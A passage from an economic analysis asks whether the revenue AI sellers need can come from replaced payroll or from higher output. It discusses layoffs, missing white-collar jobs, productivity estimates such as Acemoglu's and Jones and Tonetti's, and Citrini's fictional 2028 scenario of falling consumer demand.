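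If average pay had stayed the same, Klarna's smaller workforce would have saved the company about $330 million. The actual saving was about $106 million, so roughly two thirds of the potential saving went into higher average pay. Part of that rise may only mean that lower-paid people left, in which case the potential saving was less than $330 million. But Klarna had promised its staff a share of the gains from AI. The workers who stay can therefore compete with AI sellers for the money saved, especially if the firm depends on them to run the new system.

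In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. A month later it reversed the entire cut, admitting that the jobs were not redundant and offering to let the workers stay. The case is tiny, but it is an example of a firm that cut jobs based on what it expected AI to do.

In a 2026 memo, Meta linked its layoffs to its other investments, by far the largest of which is AI. A company can cut staff to help pay for AI even if AI does none of their work.

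Layoffs would save Meta little compared with what it is investing. If it cut 10,000 people who cost it $400,000 each, it would save $4 billion a year, or about 3% of its planned capex for 2026. More importantly, Meta is one of the companies making the investment, so moving money from wages to data centres only helps to finance the boom. Chip makers gain revenue, but Meta still has to earn the money back from customers.

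### Which budgets pay for AI

Chief information officers approve AI purchases, so they should know whether the money comes from wages. At a time when the hyperscalers were spending about $100 billion a year on AI, Morgan Stanley asked these officers where their AI budgets came from. 41% said new money, 35% said existing software budgets, and only 6% said professional services, such as outside consultants.

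These answers suggest that AI at first competed with other software and very little with workers. But the survey dates from early in the boom, before agents could do long tasks, and a chief information officer may not know what happens to payroll in other departments. If a company bought an AI support agent for $2 million and later cut $5 million from the support department's wages, the technology department would report the $2 million as new money, although the wage savings more than paid for it.

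Most large firms can also still afford the spending without cutting anything. Anthropic's biggest corporate customers spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. For a company with $10 billion of expenses, that is less than $10 million, about the cost of 100 employees. A firm of that size can cover that from its normal budget growth.

Software budgets can't supply the revenue the investment needs, though. If the AI industry needs $2.5 trillion a year, that is more than the entire revenue of the technology companies in the S&P 1500, including hardware and consumer sales. To keep increasing their AI spending, firms must either sell more or spend less on something else. Hinton's claim is therefore much more plausible about future AI budgets than about today's.

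### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimate of jobs that AI may have affected comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had continued on its 2005–19 path. According to their report, the 1.5 million missing workers "aren't being laid off"; employers never hired them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

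At $100,000 each, the missing jobs would have paid $150 billion a year. If AI caused the whole gap and employers spent all of that money on AI, AI sellers would receive slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined worldwide sales. If employers spent a tenth of it on AI, sellers would receive $15 billion a year.

AI probably didn't cause the whole gap. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, and these fit the timing better, at least at first. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when chatbots made frequent mistakes and agents could do very little office work. AI could explain a growing part of the gap since then.

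The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed trend. The shortfall of 1.5 million is 4.5% of the expected total. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, for example because the population is ageing, there would be no shortfall.

Job advertisements provide a better comparison. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. The decline is modest, since a share that is normally 20% would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

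This comparison accounts for causes that affect all industries equally, but not for those that affect AI-using industries most. Technology companies, for example, use AI heavily and also hired more than most during the pandemic. A stronger test would compare firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times, and check whether their entry-level hiring moved together before any of them adopted it.

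Recent figures on job openings, by contrast, don't suggest that firms are replacing workers with AI. Irwin reports that employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields in which AI should be able to do much of the work. In the rest of the economy, they fell by about 56,000. But one month's change can easily be noise, and openings don't always lead to hires. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

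### Jobs that AI has created

The Economist estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, five times as many as the layoffs attributed to it. Two calculations produce most of the evidence for this figure:

- Employment in five industries involved in building data centres, such as electrical contracting and equipment manufacturing, has risen by about 320,000 more since 2023 than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest.
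- Professional occupations close to AI, including software developers, engineers and data scientists, have gained about 730,000 more jobs since 2022 than they would have if they had grown at the same rate as professional employment overall.

Other counts are similar. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, used career histories to look for jobs that would not exist without AI and found about a million, or 1% of professional jobs. LinkedIn counted roughly 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025.

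Comparing a million new jobs with 200,000 layoffs, however, makes AI's effect on employment look too favourable, because it leaves out the jobs firms never filled. The Economist thinks the new jobs probably also more than offset weaker hiring in many back-office roles, but it doesn't estimate that loss. It also acknowledges that AI did not create all the above-trend jobs. If AI slows hiring in the professions used as a benchmark, the number of software developers will appear to grow faster by comparison, and the method will count the difference as jobs created by AI.

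The construction jobs are a real benefit of the boom for workers, but they also add to the investment that AI revenue has to recover. An electrician's wages for wiring a data centre, for example, come out of capex. These jobs last only as long as companies keep building.

Employment has fallen in some occupations and risen in others. Since January 2023, it has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of paralegals rose by about 11% and the number of market-research analysts by 6%, compared with about 2.5% for all workers. Paralegals search and summarise documents, which AI does well, so their numbers should have fallen if AI were simply replacing workers. AI may have increased demand for legal work by making it cheaper, but employment figures alone can't show that AI caused the rise.

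The decline in secretarial work is also hard to attribute to AI, because it began decades before ChatGPT. In Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), Wolf Richter attributes such long shifts to automation, computers and the internet, "and now maybe AI". The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative occupations to lose 752,000 jobs by 2035. That is about 3% of the 25 million jobs whose pay would fund $2.5 trillion of AI revenue if AI sellers received all of it.

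The overall labour market shows no sign of mass replacement. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in August, lower than in almost 90% of months over the past half-century. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 is also unusually close to the overall rate, which is some evidence against the idea that AI is shutting out beginners, although that rate doesn't count graduates who have stopped looking or taken worse jobs. The economy added 162,000 jobs in August, but *Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports US Economy Adds 38k Jobs in November* (2026), a private estimate from Revelio Labs, puts November's gain at only 38,000. A weak month could have many causes, and neither total shows how many jobs AI added or removed.

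### Productivity, adoption and the labour share

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that the American sectors most exposed to AI had faster productivity growth and slower hiring. This is consistent with firms replacing workers with AI but can't establish it, because output would also grow faster than the number of workers if firms had hired too many people in 2021 and then let their sales catch up.

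A firm that doesn't use AI can't have replaced workers with it, so the share of firms using AI roughly limits how far replacement can have gone. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, that share was about 18% at the end of 2025. It had been about 10% a few months earlier, but part of the increase came from the bureau widening its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function. The survey counts firms equally regardless of size, and large firms use AI more, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than 18%. A firm also counts as a user even if it only uses a chatbot to write an occasional advertisement.

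Workers' share of income has been falling at the same time. The official measure for American businesses has reached 52.8%, its lowest level since records began in 1947. If firms were moving a lot of payroll to AI, we would expect this share to fall. But it also fell sharply in the 2000s, long before modern AI, and it can fall without anyone losing pay.

If workers receive $54 of the $100 an economy earns, the labour share is 54%. If chip makers and cloud companies then earn an extra $2.30 of profit and wages stay the same, the labour share falls to 52.8% ($54 of $102.30). The investment boom can produce such profits because chip makers are paid up front. AI may therefore have already helped to lower the labour share, even if no customer has replaced a worker with it.

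A low labour share shows that firms are keeping more of their income than they used to, but not that they are spending it on AI. An insurer that cuts $10 million of wages and spends $1 million on AI lowers the labour share by almost as much as one that makes the same cut, spends nothing on AI and gives the whole $10 million to shareholders.

### Why automated tasks may leave payroll unchanged

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that AI has the most trouble replacing people in messy jobs, where one person combines many tasks, deals with other people and decides how to handle the unexpected. An office manager, for example, might order supplies, settle a dispute about desks, calm an angry landlord and notice that a new employee is struggling. An AI agent could order the supplies and draft a letter to the landlord, but the company would still need someone to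 do the rest.

The argument depends on how hard it is to separate the tasks. A call centre can send simple questions to an AI agent and difficult ones to a person, because the calls are largely independent, and it can then employ fewer people. In a messy job, the person often learns something from one task that helps with the next. If the office manager never reads the landlord's letters, she will find it harder to settle the next dispute. When the work is divided, someone has to pass this information on, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

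The employment figures only partly fit this argument. Customer service has lost jobs, as the argument predicts, and paralegals have gained them. But secretaries have some of the messiest jobs in an office, and their employment has fallen more than that of customer-service workers. Employers may not need to automate the whole job if managers can do the remaining tasks themselves. Five managers who each once had a secretary can share one if software handles their calendars and letters. So messy work makes a worker harder to replace completely, but it does less to stop employers from cutting the number of workers.

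Better agents will also weaken the argument, because an agent that reads all of a company's messages may have more information about the landlord than any employee does. Garicano's point is strongest as an explanation of why payroll has moved to AI so slowly so far, while most agents still have access only to the part of the work that someone gives them.

Anthropic is a good example of how a company can automate tasks without cutting its payroll. It reports that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September 2026, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Few companies have automated so much of a well-paid profession's most visible task. Yet Anthropic has grown since its models began writing code, and in September 2025 it announced plans to triple its workforce outside the United States.

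Both can be true. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and used to spend 16 of them writing code. If Claude now writes 90% of that code, the engineer saves 14.4 hours. Directing Claude and reviewing its code might take 5 of those hours, which leaves 9.4, or just under a quarter of the week. The company could then do the same work with about a quarter fewer engineers, or keep them all and get 31% more done.

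The choice depends on how much more software the firm wants. A bank that only needs to maintain its old systems may choose to spend less on wages. Anthropic sells software in a very fast-growing market and has far more projects than engineers to do them, so it has good reason to keep hiring. It is unusual in this respect, so its example is weak evidence of what a typical employer would do with the same tools.

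Payroll falls in this example only if the firm's demand for software grows by less than 31%. If demand grows by more, the firm needs additional engineers even though Claude writes nearly all the code. It also buys more AI, and pays for both from the extra software's earnings.

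## Whether AI can pay by raising output instead

When work becomes cheaper, firms often want more of it. In the quick-to-check example, the agent cut the cost of a task from $240 to $110 and the human time from 4 hours to 1.7. Suppose a firm used to do 100 of these tasks a month for $24,000, and now finds 250 worth doing, for $27,500. Its staff then spend 425 hours a month on the tasks, up from 400, and AI sellers receive $2,000 of the $27,500.

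None of that $2,000 comes out of wages. The firm never paid anyone to do the extra 150 tasks because each is worth less than $240 to it, though more than $110.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes the same effect for whole industries in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, written for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). Lower costs lead even monopolists to cut prices, and customers then buy more. So if productivity doubles, employment may fall, but by less than half. Workers can also move to industries where productivity grows more slowly, as they once moved from farms to factories and later to services.

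AI is also replacing some human work. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

### Consumers, advertisers and new products

Households can pay for AI without any employer cutting its payroll, but subscriptions alone can't bring in $2.5 trillion a year, the target used earlier. Reaching that target at $20 a month would take 10.4 billion subscribers, more people than there are on Earth. Advertising can earn money from users who won't pay. At $100 a year from each of a billion users, it would bring in $100 billion, or 4% of the target.

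OpenAI expects to need other customers. *AI Capex* (Fraser Jenkins, 2025), a note for the investment firm AllianceBernstein, reports that in late 2025 the company projected revenue of $30 billion in 2026 and $200 billion in 2030. ChatGPT would supply just under half of its future revenue, and the rest would come from developers, AI agents and new products such as shopping tools and personalised advertising. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it is roughly on plan for this year, but even $200 billion is only 8% of the target.

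New products and faster research could be worth much more. If a drug company spends $200 million on AI and finds a medicine that earns $1 billion a year, it can pay for the AI without laying off any chemists. Existing wage bills and software budgets don't show how large this market could be, so the best guide is how much AI might add to total output.

### How much extra output would be enough

World output in 2026 is about $123.6 trillion and American output $31.8 trillion, according to IMF projections in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The $2.5 trillion is therefore 2% of world output. But output has to rise by more than that, because customers won't buy AI if its sellers take the whole gain.

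| Share of the gain that AI sellers keep | Extra world output needed | Compared with 2026 output | Extra growth a year, over five years | Extra growth a year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $5 trillion | 4% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| A quarter | $10 trillion | 8% | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| A tenth | $25 trillion | 20% | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |

The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If sellers keep a quarter of the gain and it has to arrive within five years, growth would have to rise to almost 5%. Syverson estimates that earlier technologies of this importance raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. At that share, the extra growth needed is slightly above Syverson's range over five years and below it over ten.

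Measured growth doesn't have to speed up by this much. Fraser Jenkins points out that ageing populations, climate change and weaker trade may slow growth by about as much as AI raises it. AI could then pay for itself even if growth stayed the same, because growth would have been lower without it.

A firm can increase its sales without increasing total output, though. If a travel agency uses AI to write better advertisements and takes $1 million of bookings from a rival, it can easily afford the AI, but the rival loses $1 million of bookings. AI sellers can earn some revenue from this competition, but travel agencies as a whole have to pay for the AI out of the same total sales.

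### Acemoglu's calculation and its rivals

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known low one. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, sets out how simple the central calculation is:

1. Tasks worth about 20% of American GDP are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them.
2. Firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and 20% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP.
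3. In early experiments, AI saved a little under 30% of labour costs. Labour makes up just over half the cost of a task, so the total saving is about 15%.
4. The gain is 4.6% × 15%, or about 0.7% over ten years.

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and equipment, by less than 0.55%. He lowered his estimate to this level because the tasks in the experiments were easier for AI than many of the tasks it would take on later. According to MIT Sloan, GDP would rise by around 1%, partly because firms would also invest more.

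One per cent of American output is about $320 billion a year. If AI raised output by that much after ten years and AI sellers kept half the gain, they would receive $160 billion a year from the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell at a pace of $131 billion a year worldwide. Either their sales are closer to a ceiling than investors believe, or the one per cent estimate is too low.

Part of the saving in Acemoglu's calculation comes from needing fewer workers, and that part becomes extra output only when those workers produce something else. Adding his estimated gain to estimated payroll savings would therefore count some of the same money twice.

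Most other estimates are higher. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs, and Wells reports its result as 1.5% by 2035. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, finds a median of about 0.5 points across published estimates. Fraser Jenkins's average of nine studies is 0.9 points, and the highest, by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek in 2023, is 2.5 points.

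| Estimate | Gain after about ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% |
| Median in Aldasoro and colleagues | 5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 7% |
| Average in Fraser Jenkins | 9% |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 28% |

The studies measure slightly different things and mostly cover rich countries, so only the rough sizes of their estimates are comparable. If the estimates held worldwide, AI sellers who keep half the gain could pay for the investment with the median gain, and those who keep a quarter could do so with the 9% average. If sellers keep only a tenth, which is closer to what current token prices suggest, they would need a gain near the highest estimate.

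The range is wide largely because Acemoglu's method multiplies three uncertain numbers. If 40% of GDP were exposed to AI, firms could profitably automate 60% of that, and automation saved 30%, the gain would be 7.2%, about ten times his original result. His figures also describe the chatbots of 2023, which could do far less than today's agents, and leave out new products and faster research. The highest estimate depends partly on AI producing scientific breakthroughs. Acemoglu's 0.7% is probably too low as a forecast for current AI, but nobody has measured the three inputs well enough to say by how much.

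### What the estimates imply for AI companies

Fraser Jenkins uses this range to test the share prices of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The calculation starts with rich countries' output of $70 trillion in 2024, which would grow to $88.6 trillion by 2030 without AI. Fraser Jenkins assumes that the five companies collect a tenth of any output AI adds and keep a fifth of that revenue as profit. In the last row of the table, they collect a quarter of the added output instead of a tenth.

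| In 2030 | Low | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra growth a year | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Extra output | $0.5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $13.6 trillion |
| AI revenue | $51 billion | $470 billion | $1,357 billion |
| AI profit | $10 billion | $94 billion | $271 billion |
| Profit including existing businesses | $563 billion | $646 billion | $824 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio | 29.7 | 25.8 | 20.3 |
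| AI revenue if they collect a quarter | $128 billion | $1.2 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

The price-earnings ratio is the companies' market value divided by a year's profit. The calculation assumes their shares return 7% a year until then. Fraser Jenkins considers a ratio of about 24 reasonable for technology companies. The ratio in the middle scenario is close to that, so the share prices of late 2025 didn't look absurd.

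However, existing businesses supply $552 billion of the profit in every scenario, so the shares can be fairly priced even if the AI equipment never pays for itself. In the middle scenario, $470 billion of AI revenue would support about $1.1 trillion of five-year equipment at the base-case rate, less than the $1.5 trillion that AI infrastructure has cost so far. Even the optimistic scenario falls well short of $2.5 trillion unless sellers keep more than a tenth.

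The low scenario already looks too low for revenue. Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply that these five companies and SpaceX earned about $180 billion from AI this year, although some of that was investors' money passing through the labs. But high sales don't prove a large productivity gain, because customers may be paying for benefits they only hope to get. AllianceBernstein's later note, *Proof Pending*, still calls the likely size of the gains unclear.

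### What economists have measured so far

American output per hour has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Syverson. Over four years, the extra 0.7 percentage points a year would raise output by about 2.8%, or $890 billion a year. If AI had caused all of that increase and AI sellers kept a quarter of it, they would receive around $220 billion a year.

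AI can't have caused all of the acceleration, because productivity began accelerating before ChatGPT came out. Syverson also compared industries and found that productivity has improved more in those that use AI most, but the link is weak enough to be chance. The link is much stronger without retail, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI. With so few industries to compare, leaving out the one that doesn't fit could make the link look stronger than it is.

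Total factor productivity has been much weaker. It grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Output per hour can grow faster than total factor productivity when firms give each worker more equipment. A single year's figure is also noisy.

The same study searched 490,000 transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their results with investors. By the end of 2025, about 15% of the sentences on productivity also mentioned AI. Around 95% of those sentences referred to future gains, compared with about three quarters of the sentences on productivity that didn't mention AI. Wells reports that in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 89% had so far seen no effect of AI on productivity.

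Workers themselves report larger effects. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, also from the St. Louis Fed, gives survey results for American adults:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours with help from AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

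US pay totals about $15 trillion a year, so 2.2% of work hours is worth $330 billion. This is a rough upper limit on the value of the time saved, because people may overestimate their savings or not spend the saved time working. If AI sellers kept a quarter of it, they would get about $80 billion. That could justify a good part of today's sales, but it is far below $2.5 trillion. The estimate also leaves out work done by AI agents that nobody would have done otherwise.

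*The Economist* combined similar figures and found that AI may have added 0.25–0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. It warned that this is "almost certainly too generous" in an article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

Some of the gain may not show up in the statistics yet. A firm that spends a year retraining staff and redesigning its work around AI is making an investment, but standard accounts treat the effort as a cost with no output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that the low phase could last more than a decade for other technologies.

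The J-curve makes weak productivity figures less worrying for companies that use AI, but it offers less reassurance to those that sell it. Brynjolfsson estimates that firms typically make $9–10 of these invisible investments for every dollar they spend on the technology. At that ratio, the $1.2 trillion that six companies have spent on AI since 2024 would require customers to invest $11–12 trillion in reorganisation. They would have to recover that money from the same extra output that is supposed to pay for the AI.

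GDP also misses part of the boom because it leaves out the value Nvidia adds to chips made and sold abroad. Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese manufacturer $10,000 to make a chip and sells it abroad for $40,000 to a server maker, which sells the finished server to an American data centre for $50,000. Statisticians add $50,000 for the investment and subtract $50,000 for the import, but record no export for the $30,000 of value that Nvidia added. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that this omission lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their current pace, the gap could approach 2 points by the end of 2028.

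Correcting this would make AI's contribution to growth look larger, but it wouldn't help the investment pay off. Nvidia's profit is part of the price of the data centre, so AI's customers still have to cover it.

Advocates also argue that GDP misses much of what AI produces for its users. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* suggests that uncounted output could one day make up most economic activity. Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted American AI production grew more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, yet the AI sector's output was worth only about $250 billion in 2025 (Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026)). Prices fell almost as fast as production grew. A student who gets free tutoring from a chatbot may benefit enormously, but that benefit doesn't help pay for the data centre.

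### Weak links

A builder needs plans, permits, bricklaying and wiring to finish a house. If AI makes the plans free and instant, the builder saves the architect's fee but still can't finish more houses than the electricians can wire. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such slow tasks weak links.

Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI could do tasks that account for a share s of GDP in unlimited amounts, output would be multiplied by:

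(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that replaces half of all labour, which is equivalent to a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output would rise by just under a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by half, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

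Whether AI can pay by raising output therefore depends mainly on how far firms can work around their slowest tasks. The builder might switch to factory-made walls with the wiring already inside, which would make electricians less of a bottleneck. Firms usually have more such options over ten years than over one.

If AI sellers keep a quarter of the added output, a rise of nearly a fifth would still be more than double what they need. But weak links make it hard for them to keep that much. As AI makes the tasks it does abundant, their price falls, and customers spend a smaller share of their income on them. People who do the scarce tasks can charge more, so in the example the electrician earns more while the planning software sells for almost nothing.

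Weak links thus keep human work valuable and limit AI revenue. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if people always have to do 3% of tasks, the share of income that goes to owners of capital eventually falls to zero. But this would happen far in the future, and AI sellers can still earn a great deal while computing is scarce.

### If AI automates research

AI could also speed up the search for better technology. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, including research, and this produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop in two ways:

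- **Machines improve as they have across American business.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, which really means that the model no longer describes anything possible.

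The outcome depends on how strongly each round of ideas feeds the next. Growth settles at a steady rate when Jones and Tonetti's measure of this feedback is below 1, and keeps accelerating when it is above 1. They estimate it at 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for the computer industry. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a modest change in how AI affects research could push the whole economy into accelerating growth.

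So far the economy looks more like the slow case. The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, while the IMF expects the United States to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

Some AI optimists think even the fast case is too cautious. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. One year of 30% growth would add $37 trillion to today's world output, and AI sellers could reach $2.5 trillion by keeping only 7% of it.

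Even if AI can do all the research, the gains may be limited or slow to arrive. Epoch AI argues that millions of virtual researchers might not produce results in proportion to their number, because someone, or some system, has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the large gains come late, because growth accelerates only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

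Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask what companies must expect if their AI spending is rational. Five firms' capital spending rises from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In their model, that increase implies a possible boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is a useful measure of investors' hopes, but it can't show that the spending will pay off, because it assumes the spending is rational.

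### Who gets the extra income

Growth would ease the conflict between profits and wages. Suppose a customer gains $100,000 from using AI and pays the AI seller $25,000 of it. If the gain comes from cutting jobs, workers lose $100,000 of pay. If it comes from extra output, the seller still gets $25,000, and the other $75,000 can go to higher wages, higher profits or lower prices. Nobody has to lose anything, but workers aren't guaranteed a share.

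Firms still have to sell the extra output. A restaurant that uses AI to make 10% more meals earns more only if people buy them, and advertisers pay to reach chatbot users only if those users have money to spend. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that weak demand could limit AI's effect on growth and that fear of losing work could lead households to spend less. A firm whose customers can't buy more may still want the same AI agent, but it will have to cut costs to pay for it.

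## What happens to consumer spending when pay becomes AI revenue

A firm that replaces a worker with AI lowers its costs, but the worker then has less to spend at other firms. John Ganz points out in his newsletter, Unpopular Front, that wages are both a cost to businesses and the income their customers live on. A single firm can ignore this because its staff buy very little of what it sells. But if most firms cut their payrolls at once, they may all lose sales.

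### Citrini's scenario for 2028

The best-known version of this argument is *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, by Citrini Research, a firm of equity analysts. The essay, based on an idea from the investor Alap Shah, was published on 22 February 2026 as a fictional memo from June 2028. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to explore a risk that investors had neglected. Some software and finance shares fell anyway, including those of many companies named in the essay, according to Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*.

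In the scenario, software companies are hit first. By mid-2026 coding agents are good enough that their clients can threaten to build their own versions of the programs they rent, so they demand large discounts. Software companies also charge per user, so a client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies then cut their own staff and spend the savings on AI. Meanwhile, consumers' AI agents compare every price and avoid every fee, which ruins delivery apps and card issuers that relied on people's habits.

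Citrini describes a loop "with no natural brake" in which laid-off professionals take worse jobs and spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that drivers' pay falls. Well-paid people use savings to keep spending for two or three quarters before cutting back. People who still have jobs save more in case they are next. Firms that sell to consumers lose revenue, so they buy more AI to protect their margins and lay off more workers.

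In Citrini's scenario, GDP at first keeps growing quickly. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP", because the output appears in the statistics but the money doesn't circulate through the economy. By the second quarter of 2027 the United States is in recession. Software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt that $13 trillion of home mortgages will be repaid, since repayment depends on borrowers keeping their incomes. In June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, shares are 38% below their peak, and the labour share has fallen from 56% to 46% of GDP.

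Some of the scenario's numbers are hard to reconcile. Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. But it also says that white-collar workers account for about 75% of this spending, so if 2% of them, with average spending habits, stopped buying anything optional, the fall would be only 1.5%. The rest would have to come from people who still have jobs but spend less out of fear, or from layoffs concentrated among the best paid.

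The scenario is also inconsistent about how much of the lost pay goes to AI sellers. In one example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, so AI sellers receive half of the lost pay. In another, an agent that costs $200 a month does the work of the $180,000 product manager, so AI sellers receive 1.3%. The hyperscalers in the scenario still spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres. To earn that much, AI sellers would have to replace $1.2–1.6 trillion of pay a year at the first rate and $45–60 trillion at the second. The second amount is most or all of the pay in the world.

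### Moving a trillion dollars of pay

The size of the lost demand depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose $1 trillion a year of pay becomes income for owners, the shareholders of AI sellers and of the firms that cut jobs. Suppose also that workers spend 80 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 30 cents. These values are illustrative, as are the other spending rates in this section.

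Change in consumption = $1 trillion × (0.30 − 0.80) = −$500 billion

That is 1.6% of American output, and it is only the first round, because the lost sales reduce other people's incomes. If those people cut their spending by 50 cents for each dollar they lose, spending falls by another $250 billion in the second round and $125 billion in the third, and the total loss approaches $1 trillion as the rounds continue.

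The well-paid workers in Citrini's scenario probably spend less than 80 cents of each additional dollar they earn. If they spend 60 cents, the first-round loss in consumer spending is $300 billion.

The next table applies the 80-cent and 30-cent figures to the earlier target of $2.5 trillion in yearly AI industry revenue, assuming that all of it comes from replaced pay.

| Share of the pay that AI sellers keep | Pay that firms cut | Fall in consumption before any offset | Compared with world output |
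|---|---|---|---|
| All | $2.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 1% |
| 30% | $8.3 trillion | $4.2 trillion | 3.4% |
| 10% | $25 trillion | $12.5 trillion | 10% |

So if AI is cheap and sellers keep little of each wage AI replaces, paying for the investment out of payroll reduces consumer spending far more. By comparison, the layoffs that American employers have attributed to AI so far removed only about $20 billion of yearly pay, which would lower consumption by $10 billion.

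Shah describes a scenario in which 5% of white-collar workers lose their jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). Citrini counts half of all American workers as white-collar, so this would be about 4 million people. At $100,000 each, they would lose $400 billion of pay, and consumption would fall by $200 billion, or 0.6% of output. Fear of layoffs could reduce spending more than the layoffs themselves. If workers who kept their jobs saved an extra 2% of their pay, spending would fall by nearly $300 billion.

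### What could fill the gap

Several things could make up for the lost spending. The table shows how large each would have to be to close a $500 billion gap by itself.

| Offset | What it would take |
|---|---|
| New jobs | $625 billion of new pay, or about 6 million jobs at $100,000 |
| Lower prices | Firms pass on the whole $1 trillion to customers who spend 80 cents of each dollar they save |
| Owners' spending | Owners spend 80 cents of each extra dollar instead of 30 |
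| Investment | $500 billion a year of extra investment in goods made at home |
| Government transfers | $625 billion to displaced workers if the government borrows it, or $1 trillion if it taxes owners |
| Interest-rate cuts | Enough new borrowing to pay for $500 billion of spending |

**New jobs.** A study by Ramp, a business payment card company, found that firms grew their workforces by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI, Semafor reports. This doesn't show that AI caused the hiring, because growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. To support consumer spending, the new jobs also have to add to total income. If a thousand former managers start driving for Uber and the number of passengers stays the same, they only take fares from other drivers.

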